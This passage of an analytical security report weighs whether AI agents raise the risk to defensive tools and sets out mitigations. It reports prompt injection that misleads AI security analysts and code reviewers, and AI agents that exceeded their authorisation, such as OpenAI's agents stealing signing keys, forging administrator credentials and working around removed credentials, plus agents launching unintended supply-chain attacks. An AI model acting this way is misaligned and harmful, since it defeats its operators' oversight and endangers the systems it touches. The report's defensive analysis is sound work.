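Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, tested this on a large scale by giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits. Mozilla judged the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls and other security products, reported that Mythos Preview and similar models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. These are the participants' own assessments, and they don't measure how quickly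 customers received repairs.

AISI staff also used several models to search a copy of their own research platform. In two weeks, they found and fixed a previously unnoticed mistake that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

Public examples of AI-found flaws in security products are scarcer. Palo Alto Networks' account suggests that its models found some. The clearest case is the package service in which OpenAI's agents found flaws, but that is a general-purpose product, not a security one. Advisories often omit how a flaw was found, so the real number of AI-found flaws in scanners and antivirus engines could be much higher.

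Repairs are slower than searches because somebody has to write, test and install them. A repair may also leave other routes open, as happened with Defender and OpenAI's package service.

Defenders can have little time to patch a flaw before attackers exploit it, as happened with PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had exploited the flaws on a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation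 confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

The defenders found those flaws first and had a fix within days, so the fourth premise is not always true. If attackers had run the same audits a month earlier, nobody would have known to restrict access to anything. Finding flaws first matters a great deal because an attacker needs only one that the defenders missed. Suppose a scanner's maker finds and fixes 90% of its flaws, and an attacker independently finds ten of the original flaws. The chance that at least one of the ten still works is about 65%. If both sides use similar models, however, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the maker's early search will protect its customers better than in this example.

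The NCSC expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term. Martin reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said autonomous defence was not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* adds that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that a defender's agent that crashes a server interrupts the business it was protecting, whereas an attacker's agent loses only one target.

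Public figures do not yet show attackers gaining an advantage over defenders. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC described a rise in AI-assisted attacks, but this doesn't contradict the earlier report because those attacks mostly used old weaknesses such as exposed keys. However, companies can be slow to install fixes, and attackers may start using the newly found flaws later.

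### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). A November Futurism report on Binance's own investigation says the hackers spent months preparing, using fake job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacked tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element in the attack, since the other steps needed no AI. In his view, the important change was that the victim had AI, not that AI had made the attacker stronger.

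If Segal is right, the theft gives little support to the third premise. Patient people planned it over months, and the speed or low cost of an AI agent would not explain their success. The theft does support a different concern, that companies create new targets when they give AI tools access to important systems. An AI security analyst that can lock accounts or change a firewall would be the same kind of target.

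The case is hard to classify because the tool was internal and not clearly defensive, but that may not matter much. An assistant that reads outsiders' messages and can reach valuable systems has the features described in the first two premises, whatever its purpose. Many companies are now giving ordinary office software these features, which weakens the claim that defensive tools are special.

### Faster attacks and new kinds of attack

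Agents could make familiar attacks cheaper, faster, more persistent or better coordinated. They could also make previously impossible attacks possible, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

| Change | Best evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra to take over a hardened network | Simulation without a security team |
| Greater speed | Forgotten keys found in minutes, according to the NCSC | Mostly preventable weaknesses |
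| More persistence | Exhaustive searches seen by the NCSC, and weeks of attempts by OpenAI's agents | Noisy and fairly easy to detect |
| Better coordination | About 700 agents shared work in the attack on Hugging Face | One incident, mostly involving an unreleased model |
| New techniques | Original research by both Astra models in AISI's test | Laboratory only, with safeguards off |
| New kinds of target | Attempts to mislead AI reviewers and analysts | Needs AI on the victim's side, not the attacker's |

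The persistence of AI agents may make an incomplete clean-up of a defensive tool more dangerous. After one like Trivy's, a human attacker might overlook a stolen credential that still works, but an agent can try them all. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model exploiting the progress that a different model had already made against a target, which saved time and money. If a company only partly repairs a compromised tool, one attacker could similarly build on another's progress, even if the two have never communicated.

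Coordination by agents has less support among deliberate attacks, since people may have coordinated both TeamPCP's attacks and the hackerbot-claw campaign.

Prompt injection is a new kind of attack on defensive tools, since conventional scanners don't follow instructions written in natural language. The danger grows as defenders adopt language models, but it would exist even if attackers had no AI, because a person can write the injected text by hand.

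Agents have also carried out attacks that no person intended, such as those on Hugging Face and on the security company whose scanner installed Claude's package. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks may use familiar methods, but a company cannot rule them out just because nobody has a reason to attack it.

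### Is the increase larger for defensive tools?

Even if all four premises were fully true, the comparison with other software would need another step. Suppose a company's photo viewer and mail gateway each have a 1% chance a year of letting an attacker in. A break-in would cost $10,000 through the viewer and $1 million through the gateway. If agents double both chances, the expected yearly loss rises by $100 for the viewer and $10,000 for the gateway.

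Both risks have doubled, but in money the increase is 100 times as large for the gateway. The argument therefore works fairly well as a claim about how much added harm comes from highly privileged tools. It doesn't show that agents are making defensive tools less safe relative to other software.

That second claim would be true if agents helped attackers more with defensive tools than with other targets, which is possible. Exploiting a parser in an antivirus engine used to take rare skills, and the people who had them could attack only so many products. If an agent can supply those skills for a few hundred dollars, attackers may turn to products that were previously not worth the effort. The large gains in exploitation that Epoch AI found would matter most for these products.

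There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Attackers generally prefer the easiest route, and in the incidents the NCSC described, that was usually an exposed key or a similar oversight. If agents find such mistakes everywhere, attackers may have less need to break an antivirus engine. Makers of security products can often afford thorough AI audits, and products such as Defender install most fixes automatically. Old, unmaintained programs get neither benefit. The fourth premise may therefore be less true of well-supported defensive tools than of most software.

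The comparison also depends on the tool. The argument fits a mail gateway well, because the gateway reads attachments from anyone and holds a company's correspondence. It also fits an AI analyst with permission to change the firewall, which attackers can also target through prompt injection. It fits poorly for a malware sandbox with no credentials and little access to other systems, where agents may add less risk than to an ordinary web server.

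Existing benchmarks can't show whether AI agents raise the risk to defensive tools. Those in Epoch AI's index test models on browsers, the Linux kernel, web applications and simulated networks, and the only one explicitly about defence tests their ability to write detection rules. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would give the same agents equal budgets to attack security products and ordinary programs of similar size and quality.

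## Ways to limit the damage when a defensive tool fails

A company can limit the harm from a defensive tool's failure whether or not AI agents have made failure more likely. Most measures reduce the company's reliance on one of the five trust assumptions. None removes an assumption completely, and most add delay, expense or inconvenience.

### Safer file reading and lower privilege

Developers can isolate the code a scanner uses to parse files, so that an attacker who exploits a bug in that code controls only a process with few privileges. Microsoft added such a sandbox to Defender in 2018, though customers at first had to turn it on. Passing data between the sandboxed process and the privileged one takes time, which matters for a program that checks almost every file on a machine.

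Makers can also rewrite parsers in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which normally stops a program from writing outside the memory it reserved. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities in about six years, as it wrote more of its new code in such languages. Rewriting a scanner's parsers is a lot of work, because a product may contain dozens of old ones. A safe language also doesn't prevent logic errors, such as running a command hidden in a file name. A parser that stops safely on a malformed file may still disable the scanner until it restarts.

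The 2024 CrowdStrike outage led Microsoft to reconsider where security products run. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview that would let security companies build products that run outside the Windows kernel, as ordinary applications do. If such a product crashes, Windows should keep working. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET told CIO Dive that the outage would probably have been much less severe if CrowdStrike's Falcon had run this way. But Geller (2026) reports that customers may wait years for the results. Products outside the kernel may also be less able to monitor other programs, and malware that reaches the kernel could disable them.

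Moving a security product out of the kernel doesn't by itself reduce its privileges. BlueHammer and RedSun gave attackers SYSTEM privileges through parts of Defender that already run outside the kernel.

### Checking that tools and updates are genuine

The Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references*, written after the Trivy attack, recommends that every open-source project on GitHub pin its tools to a commit hash. This creates a lot of work, because somebody has to update each pin before the workflow receives any fix, and more than 10,000 workflows refer to trivy-action alone, according to Proulx. A pinned tool may also load other components that are not pinned, as old versions of trivy-action did.

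GitHub (2026) acknowledged both problems in March and announced a lock file for workflows. The file would record the hash of every component, including those that other components load, and a workflow would stop before running anything that didn't match. However, code can match its recorded hash and still be unsafe. Proulx found that the attackers had pinned part of Trivy's release process to a forged component, which made their change look like good practice.

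A tool's maker can protect users who don't pin by publishing releases that nobody can alter, even with the project's own credentials. This protects existing versions but doesn't stop an attacker from publishing a new one. It can also make repairs harder. GitHub treated the altered trivy-action labels as locked, so the Trivy team could not reuse the old names for the genuine code, according to GitHub's advisory. The team published that code under slightly different names, and users had to edit their workflows.

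Signed provenance is a record of the source code and build process that a piece of software came from, signed by the system that built it. With it, users can reject a package that didn't come through the maker's usual pipeline. This works well against an attacker who uploads a package directly with a stolen password, but an attacker inside the pipeline can obtain a genuine record.

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of popular JavaScript libraries. All the files had valid provenance records. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from SLSA, the project that maintains a widely used provenance standard, explains that the records correctly named the project, the workflow and the build system. The attackers had got their own code into that workflow.

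Build level 2 of SLSA's standard requires a hosted service to build the software and authenticate the record. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that builds cannot affect each other or reach the signing credentials. SLSA concludes that a system meeting level 3 would have prevented this attack, although level 3 doesn't check whether the source code itself is harmless. A much simpler check, an alert for any release from a failed workflow run, could also have exposed the malicious packages within minutes, because the runs that published them had ended in failure.

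Short-lived credentials limit what an attacker can steal for later use. With trusted publishing, a package registry accepts a temporary token for one release, so the pipeline doesn't need to store a permanent password. GitHub describes removing long-lived credentials as the most important step a project can take against these attacks. TanStack already used temporary tokens, but the attackers' code was running when a token was available and used it immediately.

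### Replacing every credential after a breach

The malicious Trivy releases of March show what can happen when a company replaces only some of its exposed credentials. Replacing all of them is difficult. Proulx counted at least 33 workflows in Aqua Security's projects that used one token, and scheduled jobs that depended on it failed for about 36 hours after Aqua apparently replaced it in February. On 20 March, the day after the malicious release, he found that Aqua had not replaced a key it had used since 2019 to sign Linux packages, although the attackers' code could have read it.

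OpenAI had a related problem in July. Agents took the key that its package service used to sign credentials. According to OpenAI, agents running on a different model later found material left over from that theft in a part of the service that anyone could read, and used it to create new administrator credentials. Cancelling individual credentials would not have kept the agents out, because they could make more.

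A company needs to replace signing keys as well as passwords, and to cancel the old credentials before an intruder can use them to read the new ones. Doing all of this at once may stop releases for a day or more. That is a lot of disruption for a suspected breach, but probably reasonable for a confirmed breach of a tool that thousands of others run.

### Limiting connections and credentials

Malicious code in a scanner usually has to send stolen credentials somewhere. Since most scanners need to connect to only a few known addresses, a company can block connections to all others. GitHub's hosted build machines have traditionally allowed connections to any address. In March GitHub announced a firewall that would sit outside the build machine, where even code with full control of the machine couldn't change it. GitHub later released a technical preview that records traffic but doesn't block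 it.

Blocking outbound connections works less well when an approved service can carry the stolen data. The malicious Trivy code had a fallback that used the victim's own GitHub account, and most pipelines on GitHub need to reach GitHub. OpenAI's agents used a permitted package service in a similar way.

Giving each job its own credentials limits what a stolen credential can reach and makes it easier to see which job misbehaved. OpenAI's agents had used their shared credentials for the package service to gain administrator control, and OpenAI removed those credentials from new workloads in early July. Within days an agent rebuilt the message board with requests that needed no credentials, so the change helped only where the service required them. With separate credentials, operators also have more to issue, record and cancel.

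Because any one control can fail, a company can use several. Suppose an attacker gets past each of three controls 10% of the time. If the controls fail independently, the attacker gets past all three once in 1,000 attempts. If all three rely on the same package service, one flaw in that service may defeat them together, and the chance of getting past all three could be as high as 10%. Even at the lower rate, if 1,200 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Staff therefore also need to detect failed attempts and stop the agents from continuing.

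OpenAI's published plan follows this reasoning. It requires virtual machines and restricts network access both around each sandbox and around the wider group of machines. Code inside a sandbox should not be able to change either restriction. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the services that sandboxes can reach, adding decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them, and using its own models to look for gaps.

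The plan addresses the routes that the agents used in July, but OpenAI has published no results showing how well the new controls resist similar agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the plan involved a pause in training its latest models, substantial engineering work and delays to research. In August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Few companies could justify that much disruption, but most run far fewer agents and could remove an unnecessary service from a sandbox with little effort.

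### Keeping a wrong verdict from doing harm

An AI analyst can do less damage if the program that receives its answer accepts only a few fixed values, such as "benign", "malicious" or "unsure". An attacker's text can then influence the choice but cannot add a command. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, fixed answers reduced false benign labels without eliminating them, so the program should also limit what a "benign" answer can trigger. For example, a company could let the model move an alert up the queue but never close it. Someone would still have to deal with every alert, so the team would lose much of the time it hoped to save.

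A stronger arrangement separates the model that reads hostile text from the program that acts. Suppose a model reads a log and fills in a form with an address and a type of attack. Another program, which never sees the log, checks the form against written rules before it blocks the address. One rule might forbid blocking the company's own payment system. An attacker may still get the model to name the wrong address, but can't make the program do anything the rules don't allow.

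In 2025 researchers at Google and ETH Zurich tested a more general design of this kind, called CaMeL. It completed 77% of tasks in a standard test of AI agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. This loss is modest for a tool that can change a firewall. The design may reduce performance more on a security analyst's work, where the right next step often depends on what the hostile text contains.

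Most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command that appeared among routine requests, so companies should probably save human approval for rarer decisions, such as publishing software. Since May 2026, projects on npm, the JavaScript package registry, have been able to hold each new release until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. A maintainer who hadn't planned a release would have good reason to refuse. But if attackers add their code to a release the maintainer expects, approval may not help unless the maintainer also checks the contents.

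### Which measures would have helped?

The judgements in this table assume that the measure worked properly and that the attackers did exactly what they did in the real case. Capable attackers would often have looked for another way in, so "stopped" refers only to the recorded attack.

| Measure | Incident or demonstration | Probable effect (judgement) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated file reader | Defender engine flaw, 2017 | Limited | The attacker's code would have started with few privileges |
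| Isolated file reader | RedSun, 2026 | Not affected | The flaw was in Defender's privileged handling of files |
| Memory-safe file reader | Defender buffer overflow, 2026 | Stopped | The program would have refused to write outside its reserved memory |
| Memory-safe file reader | Barracuda gateway, 2022–23 | Not affected | The gateway ran a hidden command, without any memory error |
| Running outside the kernel | CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Limited | Falcon would have crashed, but Windows would probably have kept running |
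| Pinning to verified code | European Commission breach, 2026 | Stopped | The Commission would have kept its older, safe version of Trivy |
| Releases nobody can alter | trivy-action, March 2026 | Stopped | The attackers could not have redirected locked labels |
| Releases nobody can alter | Trivy 0.69.4, March 2026 | Not affected | The attackers published a new version |
| Signed provenance | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stopped, for users who checked | The packages bypassed the normal release pipeline |
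| Signed provenance | LiteLLM, October 2026 | Not affected | The genuine pipeline built and signed the malicious version |
| Short-lived credentials | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Limited | The attackers would have had to act before a token expired |
| Complete credential replacement | Trivy releases of 19 March 2026 | Stopped | The attackers relied on access left over from February |
| Blocked outbound connections | Trivy credential theft, March 2026 | Limited | Data could still have left through GitHub |
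| Separate credentials for each job | Trivy takeover, February 2026 | Limited | The stolen token would have opened fewer projects |
| Independent layers | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Limited | The agents would have needed more flaws, giving staff more time |
| Restricted outputs | Ambient Code, February 2026 | Limited | The reviewer could have posted a false approval but not changed code |
| Separating reading from acting | Friendly Fire, July 2026 | Stopped | The model reading the library could not have started the program |
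| Human approval of each command | Friendly Fire, July 2026 | Limited | Some users might have refused, but the program looked routine |
| Human approval of releases | TanStack, May 2026 | Stopped | Maintainers would have seen releases they had not planned |

The entry for locked trivy-action labels is probably the least certain, because Aqua gives two explanations for why the only locked label was unaffected. The Friendly Fire entry for separation covers only the attacker's program. Even with separation, the model could still have reported that the library was safe.

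### How long to wait before updating

A company that pins its tools can wait before moving to a new version, which gives other people time to discover malicious code. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, in eight of which the attackers had a window of less than a week. Waiting one day would have been enough to avoid the malicious releases of Trivy, Checkmarx and LiteLLM between 19 and 24 March 2026, since none stayed available for longer than about 12 hours.

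A waiting period before using an update has to start when the code changes. Most of the altered trivy-action labels belonged to old versions, so a tool that checked only a version's original release date would have accepted them. A short wait would not have stopped Codecov's altered script, which went unnoticed for about two months.

In *On Dependency Cooldowns*, the programmer insanitybit (2025) doubts that waiting to install updates works and objects that it delays bug fixes and security patches, which companies often need promptly. After PHP released emergency fixes, for example, attackers were exploiting the flaws on decoy servers within five days, so a website that waited seven days would still have been vulnerable when the attacks began. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* adds that waiting does nothing about accidental flaws in versions that are already public.

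Waiting to install a new release also depends on somebody finding the malicious code in the meantime. The malicious LiteLLM release was discovered because a user had installed it, and if everyone waited, fewer people would be in a position to notice a problem. Security companies scan new packages automatically, so waiting helps even when few people install them, but attackers can test their code against the same scanners.

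The best compromise is to delay routine updates but not security fixes. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updating tool, has by default waited three days before proposing a routine update, but it proposes security fixes immediately. This keeps most of the benefit of waiting with little downside, provided that an attacker can't easily get a malicious release classed as a security fix.

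An antivirus signature that arrives three days late may be too late to stop the malware it was written for. Instead of waiting days, antivirus makers can send an update to a small share of machines first and continue only if those machines keep working. An hour's pause after that first stage would probably have spared most of the computers that the CrowdStrike update crashed. A staged release would do less against a malicious update that worked normally while stealing data.

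### How many tools to run

A second scanner may catch what the first one misses, but its parsers, updates and privileges also give attackers more to exploit. Suppose a company receives 20 malicious files a year, each of which would cause a break-in if it got through. Each scanner independently misses 10% of them and has a 1% chance a year of letting an attacker in through a flaw of its own. Adding a second scanner would cut the expected number of break-ins from missed files from 2 a year to 0.2, while adding at most 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a break-in through a scanner flaw.

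| Scanners | Expected break-ins from missed files | Expected break-ins through scanners | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.0502 |

In this example, the second scanner is clearly worth having, the fourth barely helps, and the fifth makes things worse. Real scanners tend to miss the same new malware, so the benefit of each added scanner usually shrinks faster than it does in this example. A break-in through a privileged scanner may also do more damage than one through an employee's laptop, which would be a reason to use fewer scanners.

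The risk each tool adds depends heavily on where it runs. A company that used both Trivy and KICS in the pipeline that published its software could have lost its credentials through either scanner, in attacks four days apart. If it had run both on a separate machine with no publishing credentials, the second scanner would have added little risk. Moving a scanner away from valuable credentials is therefore often better than removing it, although a tool whose results nobody reads is a good candidate for removal.

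### Preparing for an incident

After Hugging Face had trouble with commercial models, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warned responders not to assume that their tools will accept real attack material. A company that follows Hugging Face's advice to have its own model ready also has to decide how to test it.

A good test would use logs and malicious code from an old incident whose outcome the team already knows. It should include some deceptive text, since an attacker's writing may still mislead a model that refuses fewer requests. The model needs to run on an isolated machine without access to the company's systems. Suitable hardware may be too expensive for a small company, which could instead ask an incident response firm in advance which models the firm can use.

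Responders also need a communication channel that the attacker can't read or disrupt. Proulx reports that during the March attack on Trivy, the attackers used a stolen account to delete the public discussion of the February incident. When a new discussion opened, 47 automated accounts buried it under generic comments within 12 seconds. The agents that broke into Hugging Face stole credentials for its messaging system. A list of phone numbers and a chat service with separate logins would cost very little.

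Someone on duty must also be ready to stop a suspicious system. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping one. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule will interrupt some harmless work, but it would probably have stopped the June run if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, because the agents really were scanning the network.

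Stopping a defensive tool is a harder decision than stopping a test because the company also loses protection. Barracuda told affected customers to replace their mail gateways. A company doing this has to choose between holding its mail and delivering it unscanned until the new gateway works. It can avoid making that choice in a hurry by arranging a second mail filter beforehand and checking once or twice a year that the filter still works.
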